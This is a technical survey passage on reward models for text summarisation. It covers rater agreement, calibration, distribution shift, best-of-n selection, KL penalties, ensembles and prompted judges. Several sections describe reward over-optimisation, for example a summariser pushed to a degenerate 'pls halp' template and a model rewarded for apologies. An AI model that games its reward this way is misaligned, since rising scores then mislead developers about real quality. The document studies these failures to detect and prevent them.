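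The last row of the table shows that good performance on Reddit does not always carry over to news. Choosing the more probable summary matched a rater's choice 61.9% of the time on Reddit summaries by the smaller imitating summariser, but did worse than guessing on news summaries. This rule favours short summaries because every extra token lowers a text's probability, but the raters of these news summaries tended to favour long ones.

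There is also indirect evidence that what the preference model learned from Reddit comparisons is useful for news. A summariser trained on the larger preference model's scores, using only Reddit posts, averaged a grade of 5.25 out of 7 for its news summaries. A summariser of the same size trained to imitate Reddit posters averaged 4.41, and one trained on the news highlights themselves averaged 5.40 with summaries about 70% longer.

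### Harder comparisons or a worse model

When both summaries came from a summariser trained on human judgements, the larger preference model agreed with raters only 62.3% of the time. The model may have been worse at judging this summariser's work, or the summaries may have been so close in quality that raters chose partly at random. Agreement between two raters also fell, to 60.4%, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

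The earlier calculation of how often each judge is right, which assumes independent errors, gives these results:

| Source of the summaries | Two raters agree | Model and rater agree | Rater right | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller imitating summariser, Reddit | 68.6% | 70.8% | 80% | 84% |
| Larger imitating summariser, Reddit | 70.8% | 69.7% | 82% | 81% |
| Summariser trained on human judgements, Reddit | 60.4% | 62.3% | 73% | 77% |
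| Summariser trained on highlights, news | 66.9% | 66.5% | 79% | 78% |

The third row suggests that the comparisons became harder for everyone and the model kept its small lead over the raters, but the 60.4% agreement between raters has a standard error of almost six points, so the data also fit two quite different cases. If two raters agree 66.3% of the time on such pairs, each rater is right 79% of the time and the model only 71%, so the model has become clearly worse than a person. If they agree 54.5% of the time, the model is right 91% of the time and has improved. Cutting the standard error to two points would take about 600 pairs, each judged by two raters.

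The preference model's training data also included summaries by a similar writer. About 23% of the training comparisons included a summary by an earlier, smaller summariser that the researchers had trained on a preference model's scores. There is no such overlap when a developer applies an old preference model to another company's summariser.

### Choices collected before and during training

Ziegler and colleagues expected a preference model to do badly on summaries unlike those it had learned from, and tested a remedy. They trained two summarisers, each using a preference model that learned from 60,000 human choices. For the first, raters chose only among summaries by the original language model. For the second, raters kept choosing among new summaries during training, and the researchers retrained the preference model 19 times.

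Raters preferred the summariser trained with fresh choices on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. The researchers noticed that the other summariser often wrote inaccurate summaries.

This supports the idea that a preference model needs examples of the writing it will score, but the evidence is weak. The raters were the same people who rewarded copying, and results varied considerably between training runs. In the same comparisons, the summariser trained with 60,000 choices beat one trained with 30,000 on only 40% of Reddit posts, which suggests that chance can produce differences of this size. Fresh choices also made almost no difference in two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Those tasks needed only about 5,000 choices, so the original samples may already have covered what the model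 had to learn.

### Translated posts and summaries

A cleaner test is to change the text but keep the human choices. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) used a public preference model trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons. They used software to translate the posts, the summaries or both into French, German or Spanish, and checked how often the model still gave the higher score to the summary raters had chosen in English.

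| Translated | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Posts only | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Summaries only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by almost seven points, and translating the posts lowered it by two. The translation software may have caused some of the drop, because a clumsy translation can make the better summary worse.

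Translating the posts into French may have had little effect because the model coped well with French, or because it made little use of the posts. LeVine and colleagues also scrambled the English texts by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. Even when the posts had become random words, accuracy fell less than the researchers expected. This model therefore seems to have judged summaries largely by how they read, which doesn't show whether a summary gets a name wrong or leaves out a request. OpenAI's own models did use the post, at least to reject titles taken from other posts.

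### Confidence that stays high

The right-hand column of the table shows calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A preference model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own choice, calculated from the gap between the two scores. A model that is 80% confident in each of 100 comparisons is well calibrated if raters made the same choice in 80 of them, and overconfident if they did so in only 65.

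To calculate the calibration error, LeVine and colleagues sorted comparisons into ten groups by confidence. They took the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, then averaged these differences, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model makes 60 choices with an average confidence of 90% and gets 75% of them right, and makes 40 with an average confidence of 65% and gets 60% right. The differences are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

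If nearly all of the calibration error in LeVine and colleagues' test was overconfidence, adding that error to the accuracy gives the model's average confidence, about 87% for the English texts and 86% with translated summaries. With translated summaries, then, confidence dropped by only one point while accuracy dropped by almost seven. With translated posts, confidence fell to about 81%, a larger drop than in accuracy, which would explain why calibration improved.

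Scrambling the summaries produced a similar pattern. When the researchers changed a few words, accuracy fell faster than confidence. When they changed most of the words, confidence also dropped sharply, and calibration was better than on unchanged text. Raters' original choices mean little once a summary is mostly random words, so the result for heavy scrambling only describes the model's behaviour. The translated summaries resembled English ones with about 15% of the words changed.

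Slightly unfamiliar text is therefore the most dangerous kind. If a preference model gives two summaries nearly the same score, a developer can discard the comparison or send it to a person. On slightly unfamiliar summaries, the model makes more wrong choices but the gaps between its scores stay wide, so the developer can't detect the problem from the scores. This is also the most likely situation in practice, since a new version of a summariser usually writes somewhat differently from the old one and almost never produces random words.

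A developer can correct overconfidence by shrinking all the scores, but finding the right amount requires human comparisons of the new material. Shrinking the scores leaves every ranking unchanged, so it does not recover the lost accuracy.

### Detecting unfamiliar text

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone. They borrowed a formula from image classification, called the energy score:

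energy = −log(e^r(x, A) + e^r(x, B))

r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the two summaries' scores. The energy is high when both scores are low, which the researchers took as a sign that the text is unlike the training data. Pairs with translated summaries had higher energy than ordinary pairs 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 63% when only the posts were translated and 77% when both the posts and the summaries were.

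These are weak results for telling French from English, which ordinary software does almost perfectly. When only the posts or only the summaries were in another language, a threshold that classified 95% of one kind of pair correctly misclassified about 71% of the other kind. Detection improved as the researchers scrambled more words, so it worked best on text where the model's low confidence was already a good guide.

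The formula has a deeper problem when applied to preference models, because the general level of a document's scores is arbitrary. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 give an energy of −1.57. If the model scored every summary of that post 5 lower, its choices and confidence would be the same, but the energy would be 3.43. Two bad summaries of an ordinary post would also have a high energy. A developer with access to the training data would probably do better by comparing new texts with it directly. LeVine and colleagues avoided that approach because developers often do not release the data.

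### Scores taken from a summariser

Direct preference optimisation is a way to train a summariser on human comparisons without building a separate preference model. It raises the probability of the summary a rater chose relative to the one the rater rejected. The trained summariser can then also serve as a judge, because its probabilities imply a score:

implied score = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

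The constant β sets the scale. A summary gets a high score if training made it more probable.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared these implied scores with those of ordinary preference models trained on the same data. In one experiment, where a model with two billion parameters learned from OpenAI's Reddit comparisons and then judged news summaries, the ordinary preference model was more accurate. Across their main experiments, which mostly used chatbot answers, ordinary models did better in 52% of tests on familiar data and in over 90% of tests on unfamiliar data, where the average difference was about three points.

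Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced the weakness of implied scores to their dependence on exact wording in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. An ordinary preference model calculates its score from an internal representation of the whole text, which is similar for texts that mean the same thing. An implied score depends on the probability of each token. If training makes "I forgot to give my boss my schedule" more probable, it can make "My manager never got my hours from me" less probable, although both are true.

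In a simple test, researchers trained ordinary preference models and models with implied scores to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the ordinary models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implied scores were right only about 2% of the time. In more realistic tests on chatbot answers, ordinary models usually did better on paraphrases and translations, though their accuracy also fell. On the new subjects of mathematics and programming, implied scores did as well or better. Moving from Reddit to news changes both subject and wording, so the news result of Lin and colleagues does not contradict these findings.

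The choice of method also seems to affect how well the summariser itself performs on new documents. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained summarisers on OpenAI's Reddit comparisons and had GPT-5-nano, a small general language model, compare their output with the reference summaries. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred the summariser's version for one of the two models they tested.

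| Training | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond general language training | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Imitating Reddit summaries | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on a preference model's scores (GRPO) | 62.6% | 58.8% |

In a study by Karouzos and colleagues, summarisers trained with direct preference optimisation and with GRPO did equally well on news, but direct preference optimisation had gained far more on Reddit. Its score therefore fell by 32 points from Reddit to news, while GRPO's fell by four. The researchers conclude that direct preference optimisation specialises too much in its training material, but the larger fall reflects an extra gain on Reddit that did not carry over. The untrained model also fell by 29 points, so a large part of any drop may come from the articles and their reference summaries. The researchers had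 checked GPT-5-nano's judgements against people's only on question answering.

Training on artificial comparisons, in which a stronger model's summary of an article was always marked as better than the published highlights, gave much better news results. With direct preference optimisation, the share rose to 78.5%. However, about 10% of the resulting summaries followed one template, which began with "The article discusses" and went on to what the author argues or recommends. Only about 0.2% of the Reddit-trained summarisers' summaries and of the reference summaries followed it. GPT-5-nano judged one article at a time, so it could not detect the repetition, and neither could a preference model that scores one summary at a time.

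### Preference models trained on something else

Many developers use a ready-made preference model trained on chatbot answers. Lin and colleagues tested three small ones, each with two billion parameters, on OpenAI's summary comparisons.

| Training data | Accuracy on the same kind of data | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Votes from Chatbot Arena | 74.1% | 58.7% |
| People's choices of helpful and harmless answers | 70.4% | 55.2% |
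| GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers (UltraFeedback) | 77.7% | 62.5% |

These models judged summaries only a little better than guessing, although two were more accurate on the kind of data they were trained on than the best OpenAI model had been on Reddit summaries. Larger models did better on average across unfamiliar datasets, and current models may do better still. But a high score on a chat benchmark is poor evidence that a model can judge summaries.

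Another shortcut is to have a small preference model label the comparisons used to train a larger one. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using datasets that compare chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness. On held-back comparisons from the same dataset, the larger models scored on average within about one point of models trained on the original labels. On other datasets that judge the same quality, they scored 6.4 points below the best available standard.

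The small model's labels explain only about 1.2 points of that gap. The rest came from the change of dataset and remained even with the original labels. Le and colleagues reduced the average gap to 5.5 points by penalising the larger model when its internal representations moved too far from those it had before this training. The gain was small, and one of their models still did worse on an unfamiliar dataset than the small model that had supplied its labels. Since the datasets differed in their questions, answers and labelling rules, the study cannot show which of these caused the loss. It does show that a test on held-back comparisons from the same dataset can miss most of the loss.

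### Longer and more specialised documents

The tests on summaries described here used Reddit posts and news articles. In a contract or a research paper, the fact that determines whether a summary is accurate may appear many pages in. Ziegler and colleagues cut every document off at 500 tokens, roughly a page, so their preference model could not have penalised a summary for omitting anything after that point. LeVine and colleagues tested a model that barely reacts when the post is replaced with random words. Such a model would be a poor judge of summaries of long documents even if it could process the whole text.

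Judging summaries of specialist documents also takes knowledge that the training comparisons may not contain. OpenAI's raters could tell when a summary of a relationship post had left out the request for advice, but they never had to decide whether a summary of a drug trial can leave out the dose. A preference model trained on their choices may still prefer the clearer of two medical summaries, though it would not have learned from those choices which omission could harm a patient.

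Recent summarisers also differ from those whose output was used to train earlier preference models. The summarisers trained by imitation that supplied much of OpenAI's training material in 2020 made cruder mistakes than the fluent models of early 2026 that Liu and colleagues tested. A preference model trained on comparisons of those earlier summaries had few examples of polished summaries with a rare error, but its scores for such summaries could indicate just as much confidence.

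## What happens when summaries are selected or trained to raise the score

A developer who keeps the highest-scoring summary, or trains a summariser to write such summaries, also favours the summaries that the preference model overrates. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible outputs, which could be three summaries of the same post:

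| Summary | How often the summariser writes it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Each score is 60% true quality and 40% a feature unrelated to quality, which might be a request for advice that the post never made. The bad summary has far more of this feature than the others.

This preference model would look excellent in an ordinary test. If we draw two different summaries at random, 92% of the time we get the good one and the mediocre one, which the model ranks correctly. It makes a mistake only when the pair includes the bad summary.

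Best-of-n selection keeps the bad summary whenever it appears among the n candidates, because its score is the highest. The chance that it doesn't appear is 0.98^n. The good summary then wins unless all n candidates are mediocre, which has a probability of 0.49^n. The expected quality is therefore:

quality = 0.4 × (1 − 0.98^n) + 0.9 × (0.98^n − 0.49^n) + 0.6 × 0.49^n

With four candidates, this is 0.4 × 0.078 + 0.9 × 0.865 + 0.6 × 0.058, or 0.84.

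| Candidates | Keeps good | Keeps mediocre | Keeps bad | Expected quality | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.84 | 0.613 |
| 16 | 72% | 0% | 28% | 0.76 | 0.626 |
| 64 | 27% | 0% | 73% | 0.54 | 0.635 |

Quality rises at first because a few candidates are enough to avoid the mediocre summary, while the bad one is still unlikely to appear. After that, the mediocre summary is almost never selected, so each extra candidate mainly raises the chance of selecting the bad one. With 19 or more candidates, the result is worse than taking the first summary the summariser writes. The average score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who looked only at the score would not notice the decline. Researchers use the term over-optimisation for this fall in quality while the score rises.

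### Two ways to apply pressure

KL divergence measures how far selection or training has moved a summariser's output from its starting point. For each summary in the new output, we take the natural logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then average the results to get a figure in nats.

For best-of-n, this average has a simple form. If a summary outscores a fraction u of what the summariser writes, selection makes it n × u^(n−1) times as probable. Averaging the logarithm over the summaries that selection keeps gives:

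KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With 64 candidates, the formula gives 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the formula is an upper limit. In the three-summary example, where many candidates are identical, the true value for 64 candidates is about 2.4 nats.

Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, so developers add a penalty. Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarisers to maximise:

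reward = r(x, y) − β × log(P_trained(y) / P_start(y))

Here r(x, y) is the preference model's score for summary y of document x. P_trained(y) and P_start(y) are the probabilities that the trained summariser and the original one give to that summary, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a summary scores 2 and training has made it 100 times as probable. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so with a β of 0.05 the penalty is 0.23 and the reward is 1.77. With a β of 0.35, the penalty is 1.61 and the reward is 0.39. The penalty keeps the summariser near familiar text and discourages it from writing the same kind of summary every time.

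Perfect training would multiply each summary's starting probability by e^(score/β) and then rescale the results to add up to 1. Gans uses this to show that reinforcement learning fails in the three-summary example too. The bad summary scores only 0.02 more than the good one. With a β of 0.05, training multiplies the ratio of the bad summary's probability to the good one's by 1.5, and expected quality is 0.86. With a β of 0.005, it multiplies that ratio by 55, and expected quality drops to 0.55. As β approaches zero, the probability that the summariser writes the bad summary approaches 1.

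The table shows how far several of OpenAI's smaller summarisers moved.

| Method | Setting | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 8 | 1.2 |
| Best-of-n | n = 64 | 3.2 |
| Best-of-n | n = 512 | 5.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | β = 0.10 | 3.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | β = 0.07 | 9.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | β = 0.05 | 19.0 |

Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 made the distance five times as large. Best-of-n would need almost 500 million candidates to move 19 nats. Stiennon and colleagues found that when the two methods reached the same average score, raters thought their summaries about equally good, although reinforcement learning had moved the summariser further. Some of that movement evidently changes the text without raising the score, so comparing KL values is a poor way to judge how much more pressure reinforcement learning applies than best-of-n.

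### A summariser pushed too far

Stiennon and colleagues tested how strongly they could optimise summarisers for a preference model's score before the score stopped matching human judgement. They trained summarisers against an early version of their model, using penalties of different strengths to limit the optimisation, and raters compared the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened, raters liked the summaries less than the preference model predicted. Under the strongest optimisation, the model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

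One of these summarisers had moved about 250 nats. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its other summaries followed nearly the same template, in which someone "stubbornly" does something despite a "reasonable compromise offer", three question marks follow, the behaviour is "negatively effecting" two areas of life, and the summary ends with an insult and "pls halp". The same compromise offer appears in summaries about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a colleague who watches Netflix at work. The summaries still gave a rough idea of each post, but hardly anyone would want to read them.

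The plea for help fits the smaller final model's bias towards summaries with an added "What should I do?" The misspellings are harder to explain, but raters had probably never seen anything like them, so their comparisons did little to train the model to score them low.

The early model was trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Some of these included summaries from best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, but none of the summarisers had moved more than 3.2 nats. At 250 nats, the model was scoring text far outside its training data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the general pattern, in which strong optimisation moves a model's output towards kinds of text that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score.

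OpenAI then collected about 12,000 more comparisons, including summaries by summarisers that had been trained on the early model and had moved up to 19 nats. The two final summarisers moved 14 and 18 nats, roughly within the range that the new comparisons covered. Raters preferred their output to the reference summaries, but the experiment cannot show how much of this was due to the new comparisons and how much to the project's other improvements.

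Over-optimisation also occurs with ROUGE. The same researchers used best-of-n to compare ROUGE with three preference models, which is fair in one respect because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the summaries and ignores the scale of the scores. Raters' approval peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, for summaries selected with ROUGE than for those selected with any of the preference models.

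### Curves for the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, looked for formulas that describe how quality changes with pressure. This takes far more judgements than people can easily supply, so they used a larger preference model in place of people. It chose between pairs of texts, smaller preference models learned from its choices, and it then judged the output that the smaller models had helped to select or train. The task was following general instructions, not summarising. Their formulas are:

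best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

R is the gain in quality over the starting point, as measured by the larger model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant a reflects how much optimizing the score helps, and b reflects how quickly the smaller model's errors cancel that benefit. Both constants depend on the smaller model's size and the number of comparisons it was trained on, and they differ between the two methods.

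For best-of-n, quality peaks when d is a/(2b). With invented values of 1 for a and 0.2 for b, the peak is at a d of 2.5. That is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates, and the gain there is 1.25. The gain would fall back to zero at 25 nats, but that would take about 200 billion candidates. Best-of-n usually needs too much compute to lower quality that far. Reinforcement learning can reach a much larger d without extra compute per summary, and its quality peaks when d is e^(a/b − 1).

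These curves show the larger model's scores. If it shares a fault with the smaller models, such as a bias toward long answers, the effects of that fault appear as gains in the formulas.

Training without a separate preference model leads to the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied direct preference optimisation and related methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the trained models' win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The rise and fall is therefore better established than its exact form. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

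### How much pressure the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no simple rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence a developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

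They model the quality of possible responses as random draws from a bell curve. The best of 100 draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above it. The best of N draws grows roughly with √(2 log N). A limit of K nats allows a developer to pick about the best of e^K responses, for a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations.

The number of comparisons sets a second limit on the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this simplified setting they provide no information about any others. Even a method that uses the data perfectly can therefore find only the best of those 2M responses, so the gain cannot exceed about √(2 log 2M). The limit is lower if only a small share of the compared responses is relevant to a new request.

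A developer should therefore let K grow with log M. A smaller K leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For OpenAI's 64,832 summary comparisons, log M is about 11, and the final summarisers moved further than that, by 14 and 18 nats. They may not have been over-optimised, though, because reinforcement learning adds some KL divergence without raising the score, and the rule leaves out constants that could matter at this scale.

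The rule also implies that extra comparisons bring diminishing returns. If the gain is exactly proportional to √log M, increasing OpenAI's best possible gain by 10% would take about ten times as many comparisons.

In the theory, under too much pressure to raise the score, the gain levels off but does not fall. The researchers assume an ideal preference model, which gives an average score to any response that the comparisons do not cover. A real preference model can give such a response a very high score, as OpenAI's early model did.

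To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues had a preference model with 70 billion parameters choose between chatbot answers, then trained smaller models on 600 to 300,000 of its choices. Each smaller model selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests, and the researchers recorded its highest gain at any number of candidates. For the smallest model size, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M and 57.1% for one based on M.

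Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the square root is uncertain at this size, though its advantage was clearer with larger models. The rule held up reasonably well when the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the choices. It also held for an idealised form of reinforcement learning, but they did not train a chatbot.

The researchers added comparisons by adding new requests, with 300 comparisons for each, so the larger datasets were also more varied. The test therefore cannot separate the effects of variety and quantity. No person judged any of the answers, and the answers did not specifically test summarising. The rule is a sensible starting point for choosing how much pressure to try on summaries, but human judgements are still needed to find the right amount.

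### Preference models that agree until one of them selects

High accuracy on held-back comparisons does not show how a preference model will behave when summaries are selected, or a language model is trained, to raise its score. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google demonstrated this with 25 preference models that differed only in their random seeds. They trained five language models from scratch with different seeds, which determine the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each one five times on OpenAI's summary comparisons, again with different seeds. They did all of this at three model sizes.

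The 25 models of the largest size, three billion parameters, chose the same summary as raters 71.4% of the time on average. The standard deviation was only 0.8 points, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one model to another.

The researchers then used one model to pick the best of up to 64 summaries and scored its choice with the others. The model that had picked the summary scored it higher than the other models did. Models that came from the same original language model also overrated it, though by less, and models from a different one gave it the lowest scores. When two models that came from different language models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Larger models did not close the gap.

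We would expect this if each preference model has its own errors. The summary that a model scores highest among 64 candidates wins partly because it is good and partly because that model overrates it, and another model need not overrate it as much. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the summariser's output agreed less and less, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

### What an ensemble can correct

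If the models make different errors, combining their scores should help. Eisenstein and colleagues tried ensembles of five models with several ways of combining them. The invented scores below show how the choice can matter:

| | Five scores | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 1.2, 1.1, 1.3, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Summary B | 3.0, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

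One model greatly overrates summary B, so the mean ranks B first. The median ranks A first, as does the more cautious formula, which lowers the score when the models disagree. In the experiments, the differences between these methods were small, and the plain mean usually did as well as any of the others.

The researchers measured how often a much larger preference model scored the selected summary above an ordinary one from the same summariser. When a single model selected the summary, this happened 85.3% of the time. The figure rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five models built from the same language model, and to 90% with an ensemble of five built from different language models. The larger model was trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the selecting models' errors, but a separate general language model also favoured the ensembles' selections.

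In reinforcement learning, ensembles built from different pretrained models also gave a better trade-off between the score and how far the summariser moved from its starting point. As judged by the larger preference model, quality fell under heavy optimisation against many of the single models, but seldom against these ensembles. Over-optimisation showed up more often when the general language model was the judge.

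Yet some faults grew just as much with an ensemble. During training on Reddit posts, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the post. Training had exaggerated small differences in the human comparisons, where the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied only slightly more. Lists also became more common in chatbot answers, rising from about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons to about half after training.

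Rewarding accuracy alone had the opposite effect. For a different set of news articles, the researchers used models that judge whether an article supports a summary. The summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. "She has a problem at work" would be an accurate summary for the woman with two jobs, but it would not help anyone advise her. Ensembles made little difference here, probably because every member rewarded leaving out details.

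Averaging scores from several models reduces only the errors that the models do not share. Suppose each of five scores has an error with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average's error is 1/√5, or 0.45. If half of the variance comes from an error common to all five, it is √(0.5 + 0.5/5), or 0.77. Adding more models with the same shared error could not bring it below √0.5, or 0.71.

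The models in the ensemble share errors because they all learned from the same comparisons, in which longer summaries won slightly more often. On summaries like those in the training data, the models disagree when the choice is close, which is a useful warning. On a summary twice as long as usual, they all extend the same trend beyond the data and agree on a score that is too high, so a formula that penalises disagreement doesn't lower it.

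### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

One way to avoid over-optimisation is to keep the summariser close to its starting model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) tested this on OpenAI's Reddit data. With a weak KL penalty, all but one of the earlier methods still over-optimised, including methods designed to prevent it. The paper's own method reweights training examples to account for changes in the summariser's output. It avoided over-optimisation and performed better than the alternatives, at a much lower KL divergence. Keeping the summariser close to its starting model limits the harm from errors in the comparisons but does not correct them.

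Another approach is to lower the scores of unfamiliar text. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts a technique that researchers originally used to make game-playing programs explore. One network learns to predict the output of a second network, whose parameters are random and fixed. It predicts well for text like its training data and poorly for other text, so a large error is a sign of unfamiliar text. Best-of-n selection can then subtract a penalty based on that error from the text's score.

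In the three-summary example, a penalty of 0.05 on the rare bad summary would lower its score to 0.59, below the good summary's 0.62. With 64 candidates, expected quality would then be 0.9 instead of 0.54. The paper's proof that its method beats ordinary best-of-n applies only to a deliberately simple setting, which isn't meant as a realistic model of language. The method also depends on bad summaries looking unusual. It would do little about faults that are common in the training data, such as confident false statements, and it could reject a good summary for being unusual.

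A preference model can also change along with the summariser. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a preference model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model in training produced more and more apologies until training collapsed. The paper proposes giving the preference model access to the language model's internal activity during training, which differed for over-optimised answers. It illustrates this difference with only eight over-optimised answers and eight normal ones, which is weak evidence that the signal would reveal other faults. Wang and colleagues warn that a model and its evaluator may develop the same blind spots when they adapt to each other.

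As a side effect, the standard KL penalty favours safe wording when the preference model is unsure what people prefer. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that this affects emotional words most, particularly in multilingual settings. Emotion is the reason for many Reddit posts. A neutral summary of the wedding-dress post might mention concerns about a shopping trip but leave out that the woman is afraid she'll cry because her mother is gone.

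## Checking the scores with other judges and with people

A preference model's average score can keep rising while the summaries get worse, so a developer needs evidence from another source. A second automatic judge can score every summary, but it may share the preference model's mistakes. People can judge only a few hundred summaries, but the developer can use a simple calculation to combine their choices with the preference model's scores for thousands.

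### Why the model that selects should not also grade

A preference model tends to overrate the summary it selects, even if it has no bias. Suppose it chooses among 64 equally good summaries and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest score will be about 1.2 above the average, so the Bradley-Terry rule will predict that raters prefer the selected summary to an ordinary one about three quarters of the time, when they would actually prefer it half the time. A grader whose errors are unrelated to the selecting model's would, on average, score the selected summary no higher than the others.

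Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, partly followed this rule. They used automatic measures of accuracy to pick the best of 16 summaries of a news article. When they used FENICE to help pick the summaries, they left its score out of the results and relied on other measures, such as FIZZ. But they did report scores from MENLI, which had also helped to pick the summaries. With one way of generating candidates for CNN/DM articles, selecting by MENLI alone improved one of MENLI's own scores, while the average FIZZ score fell from 68.4 to 60.6. With another way, both scores improved. The researchers also asked people, who preferred the summaries chosen by the new method.

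A second preference model is a weak check on the first if both learned from the same comparisons. The large model that Eisenstein and colleagues used as a grader matched raters' choices on 79.5% of held-back comparisons, eight percentage points more than the best models used to select summaries. But PaLM 2, a general language model from Google that had not seen the training comparisons, detected declines in summary quality during reinforcement learning that the grader missed.

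Splitting the comparisons between two preference models helps only partly. Eisenstein and colleagues discuss a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained one preference model on each half of their data. Bai's group used one model to train a chatbot and the other to grade it. The two models' scores diverged as the chatbot moved away from its starting point. The true gap was probably larger, because both models started from language models trained on the same text and so probably shared some errors.

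### How a prompted judge differs

A prompted judge is a general language model that receives the document, the summaries and written criteria. For example, *OpenGenAlign* (2025), a collection of comparisons for training and testing preference models, uses a prompt for news summaries that ranks accuracy first, coverage second and concision third. The judge gives a brief explanation and then chooses between summaries A and B. A developer who cares more about coverage can edit the prompt, whereas changing what a preference model rewards usually takes new comparisons.

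Prompted judges need more computation than preference models, which process each summary only once. Eisenstein and colleagues had PaLM 2 answer 16 times for every pair of summaries, eight times in each order, and took the majority answer. This needed so much computation that they did it only for the largest preference models. At that rate, comparing every pair among 64 candidates would take 32,256 answers, while a preference model would need 64 scores. A judge that grades summaries one at a time needs less computation, but it often gives several summaries the same grade.

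A preference model is also more consistent than a prompted judge. It gives a summary the same score every time, and its rankings cannot form a cycle. A prompted judge may change its choice when the summaries swap places or when it answers again. Shuffling the order stops the effect of position from favouring one summariser overall, but individual verdicts can still be wrong.

A prompted judge has the advantage of being able to give reasons for its choice. If the reason given is that a summary gets the boss's schedule wrong, a developer can check the original post. The stated reason may not have determined the choice, but a factual error in it is at least easy to catch.

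According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), prompted judges are known to favour longer answers, confident answers, answers in a certain position and their own answers. Preference models can share the first two biases, so agreement between the two kinds of judge is not very reassuring when both prefer the longer and more assertive of two summaries.

### Prompted judges on summaries in 2025 and 2026

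The best recent evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who studied summaries by five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5) and also used those models as judges. Each judge saw a document with six unlabelled summaries in random order, one by a person and five by the models. It graded each summary on four qualities and ranked all six. The researchers checked how often each judge ordered a pair of summaries the same way as most of the three human raters.

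| Quality | Weakest judge | Strongest judge |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 78.8% | 84.2% |
| Faithfulness | 73.4% | 82.5% |
| Coherence | 71.5% | 78.3% |
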